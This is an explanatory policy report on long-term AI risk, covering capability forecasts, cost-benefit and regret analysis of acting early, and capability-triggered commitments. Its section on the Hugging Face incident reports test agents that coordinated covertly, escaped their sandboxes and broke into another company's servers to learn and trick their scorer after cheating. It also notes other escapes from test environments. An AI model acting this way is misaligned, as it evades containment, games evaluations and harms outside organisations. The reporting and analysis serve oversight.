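# Long-term AI risk in present-day policy, and how states can frame rivalry and cooperation over advanced AI

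## What long-term AI risk means and why governments face it now

Long-term AI risk is the possibility of severe and lasting harm from artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than today's, whenever that AI arrives. The possible harms include accidents with powerful automated systems, lasting shifts of power between states, and a future that humans no longer direct. Governments have to decide whether to act on this risk before anyone knows when such AI will come or how dangerous it will be.

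Writers use several terms for more capable AI. Transformative AI means AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. That definition concerns only effects, so a system could meet it and still be poor at much of what humans do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are defined by ability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes AGI as AI that would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as highly competent humans, unlike "narrow" AI, which works only within particular domains. Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of field mice. Since September 2026, the US government has also used "super intelligence" more loosely than researchers do, to mean AI in general.

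Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI. AI systems that help with AI research would produce better AI systems, which would help more, in a feedback loop called an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of this loop. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement, production and everyday practice, all of which slow economic change.

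Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. A system that misbehaves until an engineer switches it off has malfunctioned, but people have not fully lost control of it.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, which analysts measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. Deep learning, the dominant method in AI for at least a decade, performs steadily better as data and compute increase. Because chips are physical objects that a state can count or withhold, compute comes up wherever governments try to control AI.

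### The division between near-term and long-term concerns

People who study the effects of AI have long divided their concerns into "near-term" and "long-term" ones. The near-term concerns included privacy, biased algorithms, lost jobs and accidents with self-driving cars. The long-term concerns began with superintelligence and later grew to include the effects of advanced AI on international security and the balance of power. Researchers split into two camps, which Seth Baum, himself a researcher, named "presentists" and "futurists". Presentists complained that talk of superintelligence distracted people from real problems, while some futurists held that their own concerns were far more important than any others.

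Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up several different things. A single author could switch between these meanings without noticing. In a 2017 guide to AI policy, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by how advanced the AI would have to be. The slow damage that a present-day system does over thirty years doesn't clearly fit either definition.

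This confusion also led people to rebut arguments their opponents had not made. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with survey data showing that most experts did not expect it soon. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the two men as disagreeing about how important it was to work on the risk now, and whether such work could achieve anything. Advisers still hear versions of Etzioni's reply, but the claim that superintelligence is decades away does not settle whether preparation has to start early.

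Prunkl and Whittlestone replace the two labels with four dimensions, each a matter of degree: how advanced the AI is (capabilities), how far in the future its effects fall (impacts), how well people understand the problem (certainty), and how large the harm could be (extremity). Two familiar problems fall roughly as follows on these dimensions.

| Dimension | Biased algorithms in policing | Loss of control of advanced AI |
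|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Systems already in use | Mainly systems beyond today's |
| Impacts | Immediate, but possibly lasting for generations | Start unknown, possibly permanent |
| Certainty | Fairly high | Low for the worst outcomes |
| Extremity | Grave for the people it hits | Up to human survival |

Most lists count biased policing as a near-term problem, but its effects may extend far into the future. Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers were neglecting the possibility that present systems could entrench inequality irreversibly. For loss of control, the position on the first and third rows changes as AI improves, while the size of the worst case stays the same.

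That movement is why "long-term" no longer means "distant". *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that people who fear a rogue superintelligence used to expect the danger in perhaps a decade and now expect it within the next few years. Their community is small, many of its premises remain hotly contested, and even most of its members think in years rather than months. Across the wider field, forecasts of AGI still range from "already here" to the middle of the century. But governments don't need to settle on a date to see that AI systems have changed a good deal since 2020.

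### How fast capabilities are growing

The most widely cited measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) proposed the "50%-task-completion time horizon". METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Human working time here indicates a task's difficulty, and the model itself may need only minutes. METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading Anthropic model, at about an hour.

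*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on 20 November 2026, using a new suite of far longer and more open-ended tasks. According to The Information, as relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The older and newer figures are at least compatible. Doubling every four months, or five times in the twenty months between them, would turn one hour into 32. This is only a plausibility check, because METR changed the tasks.

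Most of the tasks behind the time horizon have answers a computer can check, which seriously limits the measure. Developers improve their models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards success in training and works best where success is easy to recognise. METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports a similar imbalance, since the three measures that showed faster progress are mostly in programming and mathematics.

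Companies' internal figures measure something closer to ordinary work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out many steps on their own, completed its researchers' tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warned that staff may have changed the mix of tasks they gave agents as the models improved. Part of the rise could come from this change rather than from better models. Specialists at the company still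 credited people with most of the key ideas behind its recent models.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, a critic of the rapid forecasts, draws a more sceptical conclusion from similar data. Naam calculates that AI can complete internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. Extrapolations from benchmark scores at the same success rate give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the length of real-world tasks AI could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Because he requires a higher success rate, his 16 minutes can't be compared directly with METR's work week. Still, he makes a strong case against reading that figure as a week of dependable, unsupervised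 labour. His criticism doesn't refute the rise in OpenAI's success rates, though the caveat about the mix of tasks still applies.

Whether AI already speeds up its own development is harder to establish. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published their estimate on 5 November 2026. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty, and were confident that faster growth in compute did not explain it. Staff had reported much larger gains in polls, with some claiming to work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. It also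 noted that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger.

Naam points to the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors speed up their own research. METR had access at the company's invitation, and according to Mother Jones, such access still depends on company policy. For now, a government that wants to know whether AI research has become self-reinforcing must rely on what the companies choose to release.

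### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had directed them to do it. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI explained that it was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must find and exploit flaws in software to retrieve a hidden answer. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI applies to its released products. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal system, got onto the internet, and looked for help in other companies' systems.

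Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026) reported in a summary of the same title that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason for the attack in the agents' recorded reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to trick it. Many had already obtained the answers by cheating, but reasoned that the scorer would reject an answer without a genuine solution behind it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, and the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

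Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. An internal team had noticed the message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided to let the test continue. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents four days later. OpenAI also found that its training had in some cases rewarded models for using similar unintended methods, which may have made the behaviour more likely.

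This was a partial loss of control. The agents acted against their developer's wishes for days without its noticing, but people could still stop them, and OpenAI did so once it understood what was happening. The agents were trying to get a test result, and Greenblatt found only rare signs of any motive to deceive humans. The damage was also limited. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content they reached was five datasets with apparent links to cybersecurity tests. The incident is good evidence that a leading developer can fail to contain its own systems and fail to act on the warning signs, but it is not much evidence that a superintelligence would seize power. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions, it involved current capabilities, immediate effects, well-documented facts and modest harm, although the underlying failure belongs in the "long-term" category.

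Several parts of the story rest largely on OpenAI's own account. The METR and Redwood investigators did not assess how far the breach extended or whether the company's remedies were adequate. More may come out in court, since California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the central allegation is that the company told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but had publicly reported 27 such incidents. No court has tested the claim, and the number does not mean there were 80 successful attacks.

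### The adviser's two questions

Anyone who advises a government on this risk has to decide what should change at home now and how the government should deal with rival states. Each decision constrains the other. A state may fear that a rival will overtake it if it makes its own developers slow down, but if it hurries to stay ahead, it may tolerate the sort of containment that failed in July. Rendall and colleagues warn that trying to reach AGI first could set off a race to the bottom on safety practices and the rules that govern them.

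The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and most of the argument about rivalry concerns them. American companies built all the models named above, and the United States is ahead, though analysts dispute by how much. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. President Trump has since said that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

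## Deciding whether an uncertain future risk justifies action today

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive range from next year to the middle of the century. A government that waits for the experts to agree takes a risk, which an adviser can roughly estimate. The risk depends on how likely advanced AI is to arrive during a particular span of years, and how long a protective measure takes to start working determines which years matter.

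### What a delay costs

Suppose a measure, such as a new inspectorate for AI developers, takes L years to start working. If the government begins today, the measure protects people from year L onwards. If the government waits D years, protection starts in year L + D. The delay makes a difference only if advanced AI arrives between those two dates. Before year L, the measure would be too late on either schedule. After year L + D, it would be ready on either schedule. The expected cost of the delay is therefore:

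chance of arrival between L and L + D × loss averted

The loss averted is the harm, in money, that the measure would prevent if it were working when advanced AI arrived. It is an average over good and bad outcomes, so it is far smaller than the worst-case damage.

A government that acts early spends money sooner than it has to and makes mistakes that better information would have prevented. A comparison with waiting should include only the extra cost of acting now. If the government would set up the same inspectorate in two years anyway, that extra cost is two more years of salaries plus the cost of whatever it later has to rebuild.

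In an invented example, a government is considering a two-year delay to a measure that takes three years to work. Acting early costs $10 billion, and the measure would avert a $500 billion loss. If the government acts in December 2026 instead of waiting, the measure will also be working during roughly 2030 and 2031. If the chance that the danger arrives in those two years is 20%, the expected cost of delay is $100 billion, ten times the cost of acting early. If the chance is 3%, the expected cost is $15 billion, and acting now is still slightly better. The break-even chance is $10 billion divided by $500 billion, or 2%. An adviser who can't tell whether the true chance is 5% or 25% can still recommend action, because both are above 2%.

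A forecast that advanced AI will arrive sooner can weaken the case for a given measure, because it raises the chance that AI arrives before the measure takes effect. Someone certain that advanced AI will arrive next year has no reason to start a measure against it that takes three years to work, but has good reason to look for one that works within months.

The formula is a simplification. It treats the measure as useless until it is complete, though a half-staffed inspectorate might catch some problems. It also treats arrival as a single event, while capabilities grow by degrees. Forecasters have to choose a point that counts as arrival, and their choices vary.

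### What the forecasts imply

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, focused on a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, gave it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. If the 20 percentage points between those dates are spread evenly, 2030 and 2031 together account for 8 points. With the invented figures, a two-year delay would then cost $40 billion.

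In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive during 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In November, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic had led them to expect faster progress. Before METR's report, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put only a 50% chance on this happening before 2029. If the new forecast is right, a measure that starts today and takes three years will probably come too late. The group published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, but doubted that these would change the main conclusion.

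Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If governments or companies do, the predicted dates will be too early. Neither milestone is itself a disaster, so an adviser also has to guess how long after it the feared harm could occur. A gap of a year or two could move the harm from before the window into it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much more demanding definition. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it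 did happen, a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, gave a median year of 2047.

Multiplying 80% by 25% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If that chance is spread evenly from 2027, about 3% falls in 2030 and 2031, and the delay costs $15 billion. This is close to break-even, and the even spread is a generous assumption in favor of acting now. If the chance is lower in the early years and rises later, the figure for 2030 and 2031 could fall below 2%, and waiting would be better.

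Rendall and colleagues cite an older survey with a similar result. In 2023, the 2,778 experts surveyed put a 50% chance on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. The table applies the invented figures to each forecast, spreading the probability evenly across years where the forecasters did not give yearly numbers.

| Forecast | What counts as arrival | Stated chance | Chance in 2030–31 | Cost of a two-year delay |
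|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Probably small, as most arrivals come earlier | Low for a three-year measure, high for a faster one |
| AI Futures Project (Halstead), August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | About 8% | $40 billion |
| Rendall and colleagues, citing the 2023 survey | AI better than humans at nearly all tasks | 50% by 2047 | About 4% | $20 billion |
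| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI in every mainly non-physical occupation | About 20% by 2039 | About 3% or less | $15 billion or less |

Recent experience suggests that the later forecasts should be moved earlier. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

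These errors don't show how much to revise a forecast about whole occupations, because test scores can improve faster than the ability to do a job. Todd also found that most forecasters, himself included, had correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

The $500 billion loss in the example was assumed. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley value catastrophe prevention with methods that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They were responding partly to longtermists, who are particularly concerned with how humanity's long-term future goes. One longtermist argument is that extinction would be an overwhelming moral loss because vast numbers of future people would never live. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people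 alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. So they set it aside and count only deaths among Americans.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They rely mainly on the philosopher Toby Ord for its likelihood. He estimated the risk over the next hundred years at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. Together these make about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

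Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures against all three dangers, including vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so a cut of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
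2. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $7 million at the lowest. It derives such figures from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. At that value, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. The benefit may come only at the end of the decade. Discounting it at 7% a year, the highest rate the government uses, leaves $646 billion.
4. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans already alive in 2025, and their share is worth $517 billion.

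Even the last figure exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions cautious and think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley base it not on measurements but on their judgement that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand worlds that fit what we know about ours. If the true reduction is less than about 0.06 points, the cautious calculation no longer justifies the package. Most of the money would go towards reducing pandemic risk, and at most $10 billion towards AI safety and governance, so the case for the whole package is little guide to whether the AI spending is justified.

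By the same cautious method, though, spending $10 billion on AI risk is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about one in 65,000. Shulman and Thornley admit that the AI estimates are the most speculative of the three, but the median respondent in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment at 5%. If the risk is anywhere near that size, the open question is whether the spending would reduce it at all.

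By their method, a measure is worth the hypothetical $500 billion to Americans, before discounting, if it lowers the chance that advanced AI causes such a catastrophe by about 0.04 percentage points. This leaves out deaths abroad, smaller disasters, and any loss of control that kills nobody. Counting the benefits to other countries would make more measures worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that achieves the same 0.1-percentage-point reduction. It would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could sensibly share the cost.

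### Objections to acting now

Some critics complain that long-term risk distracts from present harms, which is mainly a dispute about political attention. Others object to the calculation itself, often starting with the probabilities. The arrival of advanced AI has no precedent, so a figure like 8% can look like a falsely precise guess. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that experts' own uncertainty and their disagreements with one another each accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, so an average of those forecasts can describe an outcome that few of the experts expect.

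But a government that waits is also relying on a probability, since it assumes that arrival in the window is unlikely. It is more honest to state the break-even chance and identify which forecasters would put the probability below it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss affects the calculation more. If the loss averted is $50 billion rather than $500 billion, the break-even chance rises from 2% to 20%, and every forecast in the table that yields a number falls below it. An adviser should therefore show the result for several sizes of loss.

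Governments can also reason about a future risk without estimating its probability. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assume that superintelligence will arrive and ask in which direction this should shift policy, whatever a government's values. They conclude, for instance, that avoiding failures of global coordination would matter more than it usually does. A government can use this approach to decide what to prepare for, but not how much to spend.

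A more practical worry is that early rules will fit the technology badly. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). He has a point, and the calculation can include this risk in the cost of mistakes. Suppose that $4 billion of the invented $10 billion is early spending, and that the other $6 billion reflects a 30% chance of having to undo a bad rule at a cost of $20 billion. If undoing it would cost $100 billion instead, the expected cost of acting early rises to $34 billion and the break-even chance to nearly 7%. Waiting would then be better on the Forecasting Research Institute's numbers, while acting would still be narrowly better on Halstead's.

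Hassabis's own forecast limits his argument. He expects AGI, which he defines as the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two or three years, so a government that shared his view and waited for a better understanding would have very little time left to use it. Waiting also does not automatically improve understanding. Two more years would not in themselves reveal the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, for example. The case for delay is therefore weakest against measures that produce information, such as a duty to report serious incidents.

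The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest challenge. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the building of useful products and from adoption, which is limited by how fast people, organisations and laws can change. They also reject the view that superintelligence would be beyond human control. They recommend building resilience, a society's capacity to absorb and recover from many kinds of harm. They oppose policies that would confine powerful AI to a few organisations, because these would weaken competition and create single points of failure.

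The economic record so far partly supports those who expect AI to spread slowly. GDP and employment data show no large effect from AI, although by Todd's account OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, sooner than most forecasters expected. For harms that depend on wide adoption, such as mass unemployment, slow diffusion pushes much of the probability past 2031 and makes waiting less risky.

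Other harms don't depend on adoption. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so no customer had to start using them first. If the main danger lies inside the developers' own systems, slow adoption in the wider economy offers little protection. An adviser should therefore estimate a separate arrival date for each harm, instead of choosing between a "fast" and a "slow" view of AI as a whole.

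Resilience is useful under either view, because some of its benefits come whether or not advanced AI arrives. Shulman and Thornley make a parallel argument about disease. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year. Pandemics of that size have happened about once a century, so the argument doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. Better defences against cyberattacks can also be justified without such a forecast.

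### Irreversibility and the value of keeping options open

The comparison so far has treated acting and waiting as the only choices, and has left out whether mistakes can be corrected. A government that can easily reverse a decision can act on weak evidence and change course later, but one that can't has reason to keep the choice open until it knows more. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to choose later, with better information.

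Governments often have reason to wait because waiting keeps their options open. Money spent on a laboratory nobody needs is gone, and an agency with a badly drawn mandate may be hard to abolish. A government that waits can avoid both errors if later evidence points against acting. But waiting can also destroy options. If people permanently lost control of advanced AI, no later government could correct the error. Less drastically, once a company has published a model for anyone to download, no law can recall every copy. An adviser therefore has to ask whether acting unnecessarily or failing to act would be harder to reverse.

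In the invented example, early action is much easier to justify if a bad rule is easier to repeal. If an expiry date or a regular review cuts the cost of undoing the rule from $20 billion to $5 billion, the expected cost of mistakes falls from $6 billion to $1.5 billion. The total cost of acting early is then $5.5 billion, and the break-even chance drops from 2% to 1.1%.

Preparation can do better still. Suppose the government spends $2 billion now on hiring staff, passing the necessary powers and building test facilities, so that the full measure would take one year to work instead of three. It could then put off the main decision for two years, use that time to gather evidence about what to build, and still have protection in place at the end of 2029, the same date as if it had begun everything today. The preparation pays for itself if the chance of arrival in 2030 and 2031 is above 0.4%,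 and even the Forecasting Research Institute's figures probably exceed that. Most of the difficulty is in finding measures that can be split this neatly into early preparation and a later main decision.

Readiness also helps if forecasts change, and lately they have changed fast. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. A government that saw alarming evidence in mid-2027 could have its measure working by mid-2028 if it had prepared, but not until mid-2030 if it had not.

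That is still too slow if the earliest forecasts are right. The commentator thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argues that a plan is bad if it presumes more time than that or has no fallback if AI takes longer. Suppose the chance is 40%, spread evenly over the year, and the loss averted is again $500 billion. A measure that takes six months would start working in June 2027. Delaying it by six months would leave the second half of the year uncovered, when the chance of arrival is 20%. The delay would therefore cost $100 billion, as much as a two-year delay of the three-year measure in the first example.

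## Choosing domestic measures that suit both early and late arrival of advanced AI

A government that doesn't know whether advanced AI will arrive in 2027 or 2047 can still assess how useful each measure would be on either date, and what the country would lose by adopting it if the AI never came. Some measures are useful in any future. Others require little now and let a government act faster later. An immediate halt to development would be a serious loss unless the danger is near.

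### How the measures work

Incident reporting is useful whenever advanced AI arrives, because AI systems already cause accidents. A developer has a fixed time to tell a public agency what went wrong, and the agency can warn other developers before they repeat the mistake. The Hugging Face break-in was not the only incident in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a testing incident. An agency that received the first such report promptly could have told every other developer to check its own test environments.

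In independent testing, people from outside the company try to make a model do something dangerous, such as plan a cyberattack or get round its own monitoring. If they succeed, the result is informative at any level of capability, but a failure shows only that these testers could not do it in the time they had.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Developers protect weights by limiting staff access to them and by watching for large transfers of data. These measures guard commercial property today and would also make it harder for a more capable system to copy itself elsewhere.

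These measures help little unless the government has staff who can read a test report and notice what is missing from it. New York is setting up an office for this purpose within its Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. If advanced AI is decades away, such staff can still work on fraud, cyberattacks and the government's own software purchases.

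A legal power to halt a training run is an option that a government may never use. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so officials with a right to inspect data centres could find the run and order the operator to stop. A statute would settle in advance who gives the order, what evidence they need, how long the order lasts and how the company can appeal. A legislature that leaves these questions for an emergency could lose months answering them. The power costs little money while unused, though officials could abuse it and investors may be wary of it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the US government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. A power over deployment alone would not stop a company from training such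 a model or using it internally, and the Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test.

Research on verification also prepares the option of a later agreement on AI. Verification is how each party to an agreement checks that the others are keeping it. Engineers may need years to find ways of confirming what a data centre is doing without exposing its owner's secrets. A government that funds this work only once it wants an agreement will have to wait for the results or sign an agreement it can't check.

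An immediate halt would forbid domestic companies to train models above some level of compute. If a dangerous system is a year away, the halt gives researchers time to work on safety. If it is twenty years away, the country gives up medical and economic benefits for protection it could have had later, and its engineers may leave.

### A regret table

Suppose a government must choose between waiting, preparing and halting. Preparing means adopting the reporting, testing, security and staffing measures, creating a legal power to halt, and funding verification research. The table gives each choice an invented payoff in each of three futures. A payoff of −100 represents the loss when advanced AI arrives early and the government has done nothing.

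The number in brackets is the regret, which is how much worse the payoff is than the best one available in that future. For example, if AI arrives early, the best payoff is −10, from halting. Waiting gives −100, so it has a regret of 90.

| Policy | AI arrives early | AI arrives late | AI does not arrive | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −100 (90) | −20 (12) | 0 (0) | 90 |
| Prepare | −40 (30) | −8 (0) | −3 (3) | 30 |
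| Halt now | −10 (0) | −30 (22) | −40 (40) | 40 |

One rule for choosing without probabilities is minimax regret, which selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that policy is preparing, with a largest regret of 30. Comparing only the worst payoffs would not decide between preparing and halting, since both can end at −40.

Minimax regret gives a remote possibility as much weight as a likely one, which is a serious defect when the argument is largely about likelihood. An adviser should therefore check the result against expected values. Suppose first that AI either arrives early, with probability p, or does not arrive at all:

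- Wait: −100p
- Prepare: −40p − 3(1 − p) = −3 − 37p
- Halt: −10p − 40(1 − p) = −40 + 30p

Preparing beats waiting when 63p is more than 3, which means p is above about 5%. It beats halting when 67p is less than 37, which means p is below about 55%. If the alternative to early arrival is late arrival rather than no arrival, preparing beats waiting at every value of p, and it beats halting when p is below about 42%.

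These ranges are wide enough that people with very different forecasts could agree to prepare. But the ranges depend on the payoffs, two of which are especially doubtful.

The result depends partly on how much preparation helps if AI arrives early. If the new agency is still hiring when the danger comes, the payoff from preparing might be −80 instead of −40. The largest regret from preparing is then 70, and halting is the better choice under the regret rule. On expected value, with no late arrival, preparing is best only when p is between about 13% and 35%. Halting becomes the better choice under the regret rule once the early payoff from preparing falls below −50, so the case for preparing depends on measures that work within months.

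The other question is whether a halt would work. The −10 for halting in an early arrival is based on the assumption that stopping domestic companies removes most of the danger. If foreign developers continue and build the same system slightly later, that payoff might be −60. Preparing would then score higher than halting in all three futures, and its largest regret would fall to 3. How likely this is depends on what rival states do, so an adviser can't estimate the payoff from domestic evidence alone.

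A short or narrow halt would do less harm than the one in the table. If its payoff were −15 with late arrival and −20 with no arrival, its largest regret would be 20, and the regret rule would favor halting. Preparing would still have the better expected value whenever p was below about 36%, again leaving out late arrival. The two rules can therefore favor different options, in which case a government has to decide how much it trusts its probabilities.

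### Commitments that take effect when a capability appears

A government or company can also tie a burdensome measure to evidence instead of a date, by promising in advance that if a model shows a stated capability, work will continue only once certain safeguards are in place. For instance, a developer might promise that if a model can break into well-defended networks without help, the developer will keep it off the internet until outside evaluators have approved its containment. Someone who expects that capability next year and someone who expects it in 2045 can both accept the promise. If the capability never appears, the promise requires little beyond the tests. In the regret table, an ideal commitment would do nearly as well as a halt if advanced AI arrives early, and nearly as well as preparing if it doesn't.

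Such commitments can fail most obviously because their triggers are vague. A threshold such as "significant help to an attacker" leaves the company to decide whether its own product has crossed it, when saying yes would be expensive. American state laws leave much of this discretion in place. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which sets out the amended New York law, requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, but does not set them.

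Numerical triggers are clearer, but they become outdated. The New York law defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take a quarter of that in 2028, and a company could train a model with that capability without being covered. Cheaper computing has the opposite effect and eventually brings unremarkable models over the threshold.

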